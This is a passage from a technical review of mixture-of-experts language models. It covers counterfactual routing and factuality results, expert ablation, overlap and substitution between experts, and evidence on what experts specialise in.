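where K is the total number of experts that the model normally runs across all its layers. If three layers normally run four experts each and have scores of 1, 2 and 3, their new budgets are two, four and six.

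The ablation score measures how much an expert matters on hard tokens. For each hard token whose default route includes the expert, Hu and colleagues remove the expert, share its weight among the remaining experts and record the rise in loss. The average rise is the expert's score. If removing an expert raises the loss by 0.4 nats on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another, its score over those two tokens is 0.15.

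When the model is in use, each layer selects the experts with the highest fused score:

score(i) = G(i) + 0.1 · C(i)

G(i) is the expert's softmax share for the current token, and C(i) is its ablation score, rescaled so that the lowest in the layer is 0 and the highest is 1. An expert with a share of 1 per cent and a C(i) of 1 gets 0.11, so it overtakes an expert with a share of 6 per cent and a C(i) of 0.3, which gets 0.09.

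Hu and colleagues describe the factor of 0.1 as a subtle guide that matters only when the router is uncertain, but its effect could be much stronger in Qwen3. In the averages from Chen and colleagues, roughly five percentage points separate rank 1 from rank 32, while the ablation bonus can reach ten. An expert with the highest ablation score in its layer might therefore run for most tokens. The bonus is also the same for every token, so it cannot send chemistry questions to one specialist and law questions to another.

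### Factuality results and exceptions

Hu and colleagues tested three models on six measures of factuality. Two measures come from FACTOR, one from TriviaQA and three from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers also ran general tests, including GSM8K.

| Model | Routing | Average factuality | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Default | 48.01 | 38.49 | 86.43 |
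| | Random | 44.02 | 34.15 | 75.20 |
| | Counterfactual | 49.95 | 39.70 | 87.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Default | 38.12 | 42.25 | 20.02 |
| | Random | 34.53 | 38.60 | 15.42 |
| | Counterfactual | 43.57 | 41.89 | 17.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Default | 33.58 | 29.55 | 36.16 |
| | Random | 30.97 | 26.80 | 30.12 |
| | Counterfactual | 35.49 | 33.21 | 34.56 |

Average factuality rises in all three models, by 1.94, 5.45 and 1.91 points. More compute does not seem to be the reason, because in Qwen3, Counterfactual Routing scored higher on TruthfulQA than running 12 experts in every layer, although it runs only about eight per layer on average. The ablation bonus contributes more than the layer budget. In Qwen3, the bonus alone gives an average of 49.27, compared with 48.42 for the budget alone.

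Nearly nine-tenths of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's gain comes from two of the TruthfulQA measures, which rise by 11.7 and 16.8 points. The other four measures rise by an average of 1.0 point. GSM8K scores fall by 2.5 points (about 33 problems) in the same model and by 1.6 points in GPT-OSS-20B. Hu and colleagues call the method a "safe" intervention. Average scores over all the general tests do change by less than half a point, but the losses in arithmetic are not visible in these averages.

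TruthfulQA is also an odd test for a claim about rare facts. One of its questions is what percentage of the brain people use, and the answer isn't obscure. A model can improve on such questions by becoming less likely to repeat popular myths. Hu and colleagues also chose the factor of 0.1 on a separate portion of TruthfulQA, so the setting may suit that benchmark best. TriviaQA tests recall more directly, and its results are mixed. Scores rose by 1.2 points in Qwen3 and 3.7 in GPT-OSS-20B, but fell by 0.4 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

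### Does the ablation score find neglected experts?

The ablation score cannot identify experts that the router wrongly skips, because it covers only tokens routed to the expert being scored. An expert with a high score was useful on those tokens but might not have helped on others.

Hu and colleagues plotted the ablation scores of experts in three Qwen3 layers against their router probabilities. They interpreted experts with high ablation scores and low probabilities as dormant. But a specialist that the router always used correctly would show the same pattern. Its probability would be low on most tokens because it is useful for only a few, and removing it from those few would do a lot of damage.

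A high ablation score does not show that an expert holds facts either. Hu and colleagues divided each layer's effect on hard tokens by its effect on easy ones, but they did not do the same for experts. An expert that matters for every kind of token, such as one of the "super experts" with extreme outputs, could therefore get a high score. The hard tokens are defined only by their high loss, and many may be unpredictable word choices or spelling mistakes.

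The sample is also very small, only 100 tokens, a tenth of the 1,000. Each token uses 8 of Qwen3's 128 experts per layer, so an average expert's score rests on about six tokens. Rarely used experts have even fewer, although the method depends most on accurate scores for them. Averages over so few tokens vary widely by chance, which makes these experts more likely to get the highest and lowest scores in a layer.

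The random-routing baseline leaves this question largely unresolved. Hu and colleagues say only that it activates random experts within the budget. They don't specify which experts it can draw or what weights those experts receive. Random routing lowers average factuality by only 2.6 to 4.0 points, and Qwen3 still solves 75.2 per cent of GSM8K.

That would be surprising if random experts ran in all 48 layers. Huang and colleagues found that random routing in a single deep layer lowered Qwen3's scores on other tasks by about one point, and the poor substitutions in Abbasi and colleagues' test cut GSM8K accuracy to 36 per cent. The baseline may have been milder than fully random routing. A more useful control would shuffle the ablation scores among the experts in each layer and leave everything else unchanged. If factuality rose just as much, the gain would not depend on finding the right experts.

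### Separating the two accounts

The two sets of results are compatible. Chen and colleagues measured success over whole answers, mostly in mathematics. If a skipped expert would have helped with one token in a hundred, a random draw would rarely include it for that token, and the average would hardly change. Counterfactual Routing could improve factuality without finding any neglected specialists, for example by running generally useful experts more often.

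An experiment on individual facts could separate these possibilities:

1. Collect facts that a model gets right in some phrasings of a question and wrong in others, which suggests that it has stored them.
2. Take the phrasings it gets wrong. At the last token before the answer, in one layer, replace the lowest-ranked chosen expert with each skipped expert in turn, always at the same gate weight.
3. Using half of these phrasings, find the skipped expert that most improves the correct answer's probability for each fact.
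4. Test that expert on the other half, against random experts of similar rank and against the experts found for other facts.

If tail experts are interchangeable, the expert found for a fact should do no better than a random one on the new phrasings. If that expert is a neglected specialist, it should help again with its own fact, and more than the experts found for other facts do. If it helps equally with every fact, it is generally useful and the router underuses it. The test needs new phrasings because the best of 120 skipped experts will look good partly by luck. The same hindsight problem affects the single-token comparisons by Yoon and colleagues.

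Similar controls exist for experts that do run. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) switches off between 1 and 25 experts linked to a question. It compares the result with switching off either the same number of random experts or experts linked to a different question.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an expert's output carries information about a particular fact. They gave the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and added noise to the tokens that name the subject. They then restored one expert's contribution at the last token to what it had been without the noise. For expert 69 in layer 44, this increased the difference between the correct answer's logit and a wrong answer's by 0.463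 on average. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact reduced the difference by 0.032.

The expert's output therefore depended on the particular fact, but the expert did not specialise in rare facts. Lu and colleagues considered only experts that ran for at least half of the 128 prompts in their initial set, so this one contributes to many different facts. Their method also cannot test a skipped expert without changes, because an expert that did not run has no contribution to restore.

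## Whether experts complement, duplicate or oppose one another

If replacing one expert with another changes a prediction, the two experts compute different things, but the change does not show how they behave together. Two experts might each supply part of a good prediction, do the same work twice, or interfere with each other. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the loss with and without each of them.

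### Four runs of the same layer

Take two experts, A and B, and suppose the loss is 2.0 nats when neither runs, 1.5 with A alone and 1.6 with B alone. A then lowers the loss by 0.5 by itself, and B by 0.4. If these gains simply added up, the loss with both would be 1.1. The measured loss with both gives the relation:

| Loss with both | Relation |
|---|---|
| Below 1.1 | They complement each other, gaining more together than the sum of their separate gains |
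| Between 1.1 and 1.5 | They overlap, but both help |
| 1.5 | B duplicates A, adding nothing once A runs |
| Above 1.5 | They oppose each other, because adding B to A makes the prediction worse |

If the loss with both experts is 1.4, adding B lowers the loss by only 0.1 nats when A is already present, compared with 0.4 nats without A. Much of B's contribution duplicates A's, but the layer still predicts better with both.

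Each expert has to keep the same gate weight in every run. If A has a weight of 1 when it runs alone and 0.6 when it runs with B, the loss may rise just because A's contribution has shrunk. The losses also have to be averages over many tokens. Suppose a sentence could continue with "so" or "thus", and A raises the probability of "so" while B raises the probability of "thus". Whichever word comes next, one expert will seem to have made the other's prediction worse, although both predictions were reasonable.

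### Adding the chosen experts one at a time

Tian and colleagues ran part of this test on OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE-16B, at three layers of each. They kept each token's default route but first ran only its top-ranked expert, then added the others in order of router score and measured the loss after each addition. The text mixed web pages, Python code, scientific articles and chat. The table gives the fall in loss in nats. A gain is "clear" if its 95 per cent confidence interval lies above zero.

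| Model and layer | Second expert | Last expert | All later experts together | Clear gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, 4 of 16 | 0.0088 | −0.0008 | 0.022 | 4 of 7 |
| OLMoE, 8 of 16 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 6 of 7 |
| OLMoE, 16 of 16 | 0.0906 | 0.0030 | 0.231 | 7 of 7 |
| Mixtral, 8 of 32 | 0.0032 | (only one) | 0.003 | 1 of 1 |
| Mixtral, 16 of 32 | 0.0023 | (only one) | 0.002 | 1 of 1 |
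| Mixtral, 32 of 32 | 0.0050 | (only one) | 0.005 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeekMoE, 7 of 28 | 0.0011 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeekMoE, 14 of 28 | 0.0050 | 0.0000 | 0.008 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeekMoE, 28 of 28 | 0.0189 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 2 of 5 |

Adding an expert clearly lowered the loss in 24 of the 39 comparisons. The other 15 were inconclusive, and in none did it clearly raise the loss. Most of the effects were small. In OLMoE's last layer, the seven later experts together cut perplexity by about a fifth, but in all the other layers the later experts cut it by 2.5 per cent or less. DeepSeekMoE's later experts may have added little because its two shared experts, which ran throughout, already did some of the same work.

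The gains mostly get smaller further down the ranking. This could be because the experts' work overlaps, but lower-ranked experts also have smaller gate weights, which would tend to shrink their gains even if their work were entirely separate. Telling overlap from complementarity would require the loss with each lower-ranked expert alone and with no expert at all, which Tian and colleagues did not report. Their results do rule out full duplication and opposition, on average, in the 24 clear cases.

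They also tested whether replacing the top-ranked expert did more damage than replacing all the later ones. It did in seven of the nine layers. The exceptions were OLMoE's middle and last layers, where replacing the seven later experts together did more damage. In the last layer, the difference was 0.085 nats.

In a small experiment, Tian and colleagues let the experts adapt during training. They trained six-layer models with either four experts, of which one ran per token, or eight experts of half the width, of which two ran. Both designs used almost the same compute. The two-expert design had a lower loss in all three pairs of training runs, by 0.102 nats on average. Some of this advantage may come from the wider choice of routes rather than from combining two experts, since a layer that runs two of eight experts has 28 possible routes and a layer that runs one of four has only four.

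### The claim that Mixtral's experts conflict

Shi and colleagues concluded that Mixtral's experts "could in fact exhibit conflicting behaviors". They based this on two findings, that rank-k predictions diverge from default predictions and that running more experts does not steadily improve performance. Neither finding compares the loss with two experts to the loss with one.

The available evidence suggests, however, that the two experts Mixtral normally runs do not oppose each other on average. The second expert lowered the loss in all three layers that Tian and colleagues tested. In Shi and colleagues' own accuracy tests, Mixtral also solved far fewer GSM8K problems with one expert per layer than with two.

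Tian and colleagues do not say whether Mixtral's top expert kept its usual gate weight when it ran alone. If it did, part of the small gain from adding the second expert could come from restoring the update to its normal size.

The claim that experts conflict is mainly about unchosen experts, and the evidence for it is less direct. Mixtral's accuracy declines when many extra experts run, but part of the decline could be because they dilute the default pair's weights. OLMoE's default experts keep their weights when extra experts run, yet running all 64 experts still raised the loss by 1.15 nats. OLMoE's unchosen experts, as a group, therefore oppose the chosen ones in the sense defined above.

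Noise would also raise the loss, so opposition in this sense does not mean that the experts have learned contrary things. Opposition also depends on the number of experts added, since OLMoE did about as well with 16 experts as with eight. For Mixtral, the missing experiment is to add one unchosen expert to the default pair without changing the pair's weights, and measure the loss.

Experts might still oppose each other on particular tokens. Yan and colleagues' sign-reversal test provides tentative evidence of this, though it could not attribute the effect to individual experts.

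### Overlap in what experts receive

A common explanation for running several experts on a token is that each handles a different part of the token's information. Tian and colleagues tested this by comparing the hidden states that the router sends to each expert.

A hidden state with 2,048 numbers is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. The states that reach one expert vary much more along some directions than others. For each expert, Tian and colleagues found the 128 directions that capture the most variation, which together form the expert's *subspace*. If two subspaces share many directions, the two experts' inputs vary in similar ways. The comparison uses only the experts' inputs, so it describes routing, not what the experts compute.

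The distance between two subspaces is measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (at right angles). Subtracting the square of this distance from 1 gives the overlap, which is the average share of one subspace that lies within the other. Across three layers of each of six models, the average distances correspond to overlaps of about 23 to 59 per cent. In DeepSeekMoE the overlap is 36 to 39 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for two random subspaces of the same size.

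Tian and colleagues then compared the distance between experts with the variation within each expert's own inputs. To measure that variation, they took small clusters of similar hidden states that one expert had received, found each cluster's main directions and measured how far these were from the expert's overall subspace. The ratio of the between-expert distance to the within-expert distance ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969, so two experts' inputs differ about as much as one expert's inputs differ from one region to another. The ratio may be somewhat too low, because they estimated 128 directions from only 256 hidden states in each cluster, and random error increases the within-expert distance.

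Although experts overlap, the set the router chooses for a token fits its hidden state better than other sets of the same size. Tian and colleagues measured how much of the hidden state lay outside each set's combined subspaces. The share was larger for the other sets in all 18 layers, by a median factor of 1.28. In layer 7 of DeepSeekMoE, it was 10 per cent for the chosen experts and 19 per cent for the other sets. Part of this difference is expected, because the subspaces were derived from tokens that the same router had assigned.

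### Changing the expert and its companions separately

A route can fit a token well because each expert in it fits well individually, or because the experts suit one another. Tian and colleagues separated these explanations by changing an expert and its companions independently:

1. Take the expert in a given place of a token's route, and call the experts ranked above it its companions.
2. Identify its rival, the unchosen expert with the highest router score.
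3. Draw up to five alternative sets of companions of the same size, made of experts outside the route. In OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE, these have to be about as busy as the actual companions.
4. Measure how much of the hidden state the companions leave unexplained, and what fraction of this remainder the chosen expert and the rival would each explain.
5. Compare the chosen expert's advantage over the rival under the actual companions with its advantage under the alternatives.

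Suppose the actual companions leave 40 per cent unexplained. If the chosen expert reduces this to 32 per cent, it explains a fifth of the remainder. With invented numbers for the other cases, the comparison looks like this:

| | Unexplained by companions | Fraction explained by chosen expert | Fraction explained by rival | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual companions | 40% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
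| Alternative companions | 60% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The chosen expert is better than the rival in both rows, but its actual companions reduce its advantage by 0.05. If they suited it particularly well, they would increase the advantage instead.

The real results follow the pattern of this example. The test covered every place after the first at three layers, which gave 21 cases in OLMoE, three in Mixtral and 15 in DeepSeekMoE. The chosen expert explained more than its rival in all 39 cases, though its advantage ranged from only 0.0003 to 0.087. The actual companions reduced that advantage in every case, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. In DeepSeekMoE, the advantage averaged 0.084 with alternative companions and 0.026 with the actual ones. In Mixtral's last layer, it fell from 0.099 to 0.015.

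The likely reason is that the router chose the companions for the same hidden state, so they already cover many of the directions that the next expert could explain and leave less for either candidate to add. When Tian and colleagues kept only cases where the actual and alternative companions left almost the same amount unexplained, the reduction in Mixtral's last layer shrank from 0.084 to 0.007. Under 8 per cent of the OLMoE and Mixtral cases qualified, so this result may not apply to the rest.

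When Tian and colleagues compared later experts with members of entirely different routes, changing both the expert and its companions, the chosen expert looked worse in all 39 cases. When they held the companions fixed, it looked better than a control expert in all 39. The first result was misleading because having good companions made the chosen expert look worse.

They call the overall pattern "coherent overlap", which refers to the experts' inputs. Two experts can receive similar hidden states but transform them differently. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts' input subspaces overlap by about 30 per cent, yet Abbasi and colleagues found that the outputs of experts running for the same token were nearly at right angles. In Mixtral, the input overlap is about half, and the second expert still lowers the loss. Overlapping inputs are therefore weak evidence that experts duplicate each other's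 work.

### Removing one expert at a time

Another way to look for duplication is to remove a single expert and see whether the predictions change. In *Ban&Pick*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing one at a time the experts that ran most often on mathematics. They ran the model on 1,000 MathQA problems and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions over the 1,000 most probable tokens.

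Removing most of these experts had a negligible effect, although they ran far more often than average. Three caused large changes when removed, and the largest divergence was about 0.16, for expert 18 in layer 9. How often an expert ran was therefore a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

The researchers then forced individual experts to run on 24 MATH-500 problems the model had got wrong. Adding expert 18 led the model to answer five correctly, while adding experts whose removal had little effect brought little or no improvement. This suggests that the divergences reflect something useful, though the sample is small.

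Engmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about usage statistics. They repeated the removal test they had used for gate weights, but ranked each token's chosen experts by four general measures, including how often an expert ran and how large its outputs usually were. None of the 60 combinations of measure, layer and model passed their test for a reliable effect.

An expert may have a small average effect because other experts do the same work or because it matters only rarely. An expert that runs for one token in a hundred and changes those predictions by 1 nat has an average effect of 0.01 nats. So does an expert that runs for half of all tokens and changes those predictions by 0.02 nats. Of the two, only the first would make any predictions much worse if removed.

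The spread of effects across tokens helps to distinguish these cases. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of OLMoE's eight running experts in the last layer, the loss rose by an average of 0.431 nats, and a minority of positions accounted for most of that rise. The median rise was less than 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by at least 2.63 nats at one position in twenty. In the first layer, the average rise was only 0.028 nats, and the worst-affected 5 per cent of positions contributed at least 0.022 of it. An average close to zero can therefore include a few predictions that depend heavily on the removed experts.

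An expert may also have little effect because it outputs almost nothing, rather than because it duplicates another expert or is a rarely needed specialist. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this in a blog post about training models of 60 and 180 billion parameters, with 768 experts and eight running per token. In some lower layers, the experts' outputs gradually shrank to almost nothing, while the training loss and the balance of tokens between experts looked normal. Switching off all the routed experts in these layers barely changed the models' quality.

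The choice of test material also matters, because an expert that seems redundant on one kind of input may be essential on another. Kim (2026), in *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied models that process both images and text. Removing an expert changed the output distribution up to 29 times as much at image positions as at text positions. In some layers, the experts' importance rankings for text and for images were almost unrelated.

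### Disabling the top-ranked experts

Removing one expert leaves most of a token's route intact. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced DeepSeek's fine-grained design, reports a harsher test. For every token, the researchers disabled a share of the experts with the highest router scores, let the next-ranked experts replace them, and measured the loss on the Pile, a large collection of varied text.

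The DeepSeekMoE researchers compared a two-billion-parameter version of their model, which runs one shared expert and 7 of 63 routed experts for each token, with a coarser model that runs 2 of 16 larger experts. The two models had the same loss with all experts available. When the researchers disabled top-ranked experts, DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more, so they concluded that its experts were less redundant.

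According to *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025), disabling even a sixteenth of the experts did significant damage. A sixteenth is about four experts in DeepSeekMoE (just over half the number of routed experts each token uses) and one in the coarser model (exactly half). The comparison is reasonably fair because these shares are similar. DeepSeekMoE did worse even though it kept its shared expert.

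The test shows that the next-ranked experts are poor replacements when the change affects every layer, but it does not show why. As with rank-k routing in Mixtral, some of the damage could come from unfamiliar tokens and errors from earlier layers.

Dropping the lowest-ranked experts did much less harm. DeepSeekMoE matched the loss of a conventional coarse model with only four of its seven routed experts running. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that later experts added small gains in the larger DeepSeekMoE-16B. The top few experts in a route seem to provide most of its benefit.

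*DeepSeekMoE* also tested disabling the shared expert and running one more routed expert instead. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414 at the same compute, so no routed expert duplicated the shared one. Training had put little pressure on the routed experts to learn the same functions, because the shared expert ran for every token.

### When one expert stands in for another

If the right expert is unavailable, running a poor substitute can be worse than running nothing. Chen, Chen and Huang (2026), in *SiftMoE*, derived the condition for this while designing a system that spreads a model's experts across wireless devices. Let expert i have gate weight g and output Eᵢ. Skipping it changes the layer's output by a vector of length g‖Eᵢ‖, where ‖Eᵢ‖ is the length of the expert's output. Running a substitute at the same weight changes the layer's output by

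g‖Eᵢ‖ · √(1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos θ)

where ρ is the length of the substitute's output divided by that of the original, and θ is the angle between the two outputs. Replacement does more harm to the layer's output than skipping when the square root is above 1, which happens when ρ is greater than 2 cos θ. For outputs of equal length, the substitute must point within 60 degrees of the original to be worth running.

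Few experts may meet that standard. Abbasi and colleagues measured cosines in Qwen3 with an average size of 0.043. For two outputs of equal length with a cosine of 0.043, the square root is 1.38, so substitution would disturb the layer 38 per cent more than skipping. This may help to explain why their results collapsed when they gave a missing expert's full weight to another expert.

A lower weight makes a substitute safer. At the best possible weight, the disturbance is sin θ times that of skipping. With the same cosine, this is only 0.1 per cent smaller, so such a substitute can hardly reproduce the missing expert's output. Yet Abbasi and colleagues' scores were slightly better when the next-ranked available expert ran at its own weight than when the slot was left empty. If that gain is real, the next-ranked expert probably contributed something useful of its own.

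Chen, Chen and Huang checked their formula on Mixtral, GPT-OSS-20B and an older Google model, Switch-base-8. The bound they derived from it stayed close to the measured change in each layer's output. However, a large change in the output does not necessarily raise the loss, and a substitute that causes one could occasionally improve the prediction.

Forcing a model to use an influential expert can also do harm. *Ban&Pick* compared several ways of making Qwen3 use its most influential experts more often. Always replacing the lowest-weighted chosen expert with an influential one reduced accuracy on the AIME 2024 and MATH-500 mathematics tests. Making the swap only when the router already ranked the influential expert in the top 16 improved accuracy. These experts were useful on some tokens and unsuitable on others, and the router's score helped to distinguish the two cases.

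Yao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ConMoE*, deleted half of the routed experts in each layer and permanently reassigned each deleted expert's tokens to one surviving expert. They first chose the survivor with the most similar weights, then ran up to four candidates on tokens that the router had sent to the deleted expert. They switched to a different candidate if its outputs were consistently closer to the deleted expert's.

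Substitution measured this way depends on which expert replaces the other. If expert A receives punctuation and expert B receives both punctuation and numbers, B might replace A well while A fails on B's numbers. Weight similarity is symmetric, so it cannot capture this difference.

Choosing experts by their outputs raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 61.10 to 62.91 per cent across three models. Most of the gain came from OLMoE, which rose from 53.94 to 58.03. Qwen3 rose only from 70.65 to 71.19, still below the full model's 73.58.

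Qwen3's small loss does not mean that half of its experts are duplicates, because many of the deleted experts contributed little to the benchmark being tested. Yao and colleagues chose which experts to keep separately for each benchmark, giving priority to those that contributed most on its questions. When they used Wikipedia text to choose one set of experts for all six benchmarks, Qwen3's average fell to 66.80 per cent and OLMoE's to 42.54 per cent.

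The table uses their results to compare permanent stand-ins with ordinary pruning, in which the router picks the highest-scoring surviving experts for each token. Each row gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks with the same survivors, selected by a pruning method called REAP.

| Model | All experts | Router picks among survivors | Stand-in with similar weights | Stand-in with similar outputs |
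|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.58 | 70.43 | 68.60 | 69.02 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 63.47 | 58.55 | 57.08 | 57.23 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.79 | 51.32 | 48.72 | 53.41 |

In Qwen3 and DeepSeekMoE, letting the router choose an expert's replacement works better than using either kind of permanent stand-in. The best replacement may therefore vary from token to token, and the router's lower rankings seem to contain some information about which one to use. Those rankings are not equally reliable in every model, since in OLMoE the stand-ins chosen on the basis of their outputs do better than the router's choices.

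## What experts specialise in

If some experts can replace others only on certain tokens, experts must differ in some regular way. Researchers disagree about what the difference is, partly because most have recorded which tokens each expert receives, and few have tested what changes when another expert replaces it.

Routing specialisation and functional specialisation can differ. Suppose, for example, that a layer runs one of two experts, A and B, for each token. The table gives the share of tokens that the router sends to A, and the average loss at commas when an experimenter sends every comma to A or every comma to B.

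| | Commas sent to A | Other tokens sent to A | Loss at commas with A | Loss at commas with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing specialisation only | 100% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Functional specialisation only | 50% | 50% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

In the top row, the router sends every comma to expert A, but experts A and B have identical weights, so replacing A with B changes nothing. In the bottom row, the router chooses experts at random, so routing statistics show no pattern, but replacing A with B at a comma raises the loss by 0.8 nats.

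### Early findings from Mixtral and OLMoE

In their January 2024 report on Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in particular subjects. They recorded which experts ran in the first, middle and last layers on different parts of the Pile. The distribution of experts was very similar for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. It differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

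The patterns in syntax were clearer. The word "self" in Python code and the word "Question" in English each often went to the same expert, and indentation in code always did. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. If routing were random, two consecutive tokens would have the same top-ranked expert 12.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 14 to 15 per cent in the first layer and 24 to 28 per cent in the middle layer. Attention may explain the increase, because it gives neighbouring tokens more similar hidden states as they pass through the layers.

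Later in 2024, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues reported stronger routing specialisation in OLMoE. Some experts ran much more often on particular domains or vocabulary. Many routes settled early in training, which suggests that the router divides up the tokens before the experts have learned much.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suggest in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that Mixtral's weaker pattern comes from upcycling, a training method in which every expert starts as a copy of the same trained network. Expert size may also matter, since an OLMoE expert has less than a twentieth as many parameters as a Mixtral expert. Both sets of early findings concern only routing.

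### A standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a few experts receive most of the router's weight whatever the subject. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed as many of the top experts as the model runs per token.

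The Jaccard similarity of two of these lists is the number of experts on both divided by the number on either. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. The average across domains was about 0.87 in all three models. Within each layer, a "standing committee" of one to five experts ranked high in nearly every domain and received up to 70.5 per cent of the router's weight.

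The choice of token may explain much of this overlap. By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the route only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with the same text, such as "Answer:", so the recorded tokens may have been nearly identical across subjects.

Their figures for concentration fit this explanation. They measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when a few receive nearly all the weight. If the same 8 of 64 experts always ran with equal weights, the coefficient would be 0.875. OLMoE's average was 0.896, so its layers used little more than one fixed route at this position. Load balancing should prevent this much concentration across all the tokens of a text.

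Wang, Xu and colleagues also found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on multilingual web text from C4, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers they list for both MMLU and C4, the MMLU committees have 32 members in total, and eight of these are also on the C4 committees. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but the committees change too much with the text to be a fixed core of the model.

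They then tested the committee's effect by masking its members, which stops them from running, in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39 per cent to 12, 9 and 3 per cent in the three layers they highlight. More than a third of the questions received no answer. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with masking random experts or experts that are used as often. They also rescaled the remaining weights, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained without rescaling, so this may have caused some of the damage.

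Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while other experts supply specialist knowledge. Their evidence is that the router repeatedly sends words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" to committee members, while it sends chemical symbols and financial jargon to many different experts. This evidence only describes routing, so their conclusion still needs a test of what the other experts contribute. The claim that low-ranked experts hold rare facts needs the same test.

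### Why similar tokens get similar routes

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick trace routing patterns to the geometry of hidden states. A router multiplies each hidden state by a matrix, so similar hidden states get similar scores. For example, if the router's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2.1, 1, 0) get scores of (2, 1) and (2.1, 1).

Hidden states with similar scores can be very different. The hidden state (2, 1, 5) is far from (2, 1, 0), but both get scores of (2, 1) because this router ignores the third number. In measurements of five models, similar hidden states always had similar scores, and dissimilar ones sometimes did too. Hidden states with similar scores can also be sent to different experts, since a tiny difference in scores can change which experts are in the top k.

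This argument explains how routing specialisation arises but does not show that it is absent. The researchers' comparison of 100 web texts with 100 mathematics texts shows a form of routing specialisation by domain. Pairs of texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and texts with less similar hidden states tended to use less similar experts.

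Their more sceptical results concern finer distinctions. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the router's selections. These sets had a Jaccard similarity of about 60 per cent, both for solutions to the same problem written by different models and for solutions to different problems written by the same model. Which model wrote a solution therefore seems to affect routing about as much as which problem it solves.

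Whether 60 per cent is high or low depends on the size of the sets. Two random sets, each containing three-quarters of a layer's experts, would also have a similarity of 60 per cent.

Routing can also change between a prompt and its answer. In its later layers, GPT-OSS-20B routed a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon to almost the same experts. The routes diverged as the model wrote its answer to the exam question.

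Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested whether this mattered by keeping, in each of the last two layers, only the 12 of 32 experts that ran most often on one short paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts but by much more on answers. The 12 experts were therefore poor replacements for the others in answers, which is evidence of functional specialisation.

The researchers suspect that the last layers of GPT-OSS-20B use similar routes on prompts because the model is preparing the standard opening of its answers. They did not find a comparable effect in an ERNIE model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. The result is another reason not to judge an expert's role from the end of a prompt.

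### Several narrow features per expert

An expert may have a consistent role that does not match any one subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this in GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a hidden state as a few active features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable pattern in the text.

For each expert in one late layer, researchers found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. They generated a short description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into 16.6 clusters on average. The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE, roughly a third of the way from random to a single subject.

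The method may make experts look more varied than they are, because it counts each feature for at most one expert. If several experts shared a subject, this rule would divide that subject's features among them.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert might handle unrelated features. Such features rarely occur together, so they interfere less with each other. Load balancing over a small batch also spreads the tokens of a single text across many experts, even when they all concern the same subject.

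Their account can explain how routing can be regular even when experts run about equally often on every topic. An expert that receives Python indentation, French verbs and chemical names may run about equally often on code, French novels and chemistry papers, yet its tokens would still be predictable. Descriptions based on several features predicted routing better than descriptions based on the tokens alone, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.30 in GPT-OSS-20B. All of this evidence concerns routing, so it does not show what the experts do with these features.

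### Masking language experts

Comparisons between languages provide some of the clearest evidence that routing patterns can reflect differences in function. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded how often each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on each of ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language contributed more than 40 per cent of the sum of the expert's ten rates. An expert used equally for all ten would have 10 per cent from each.

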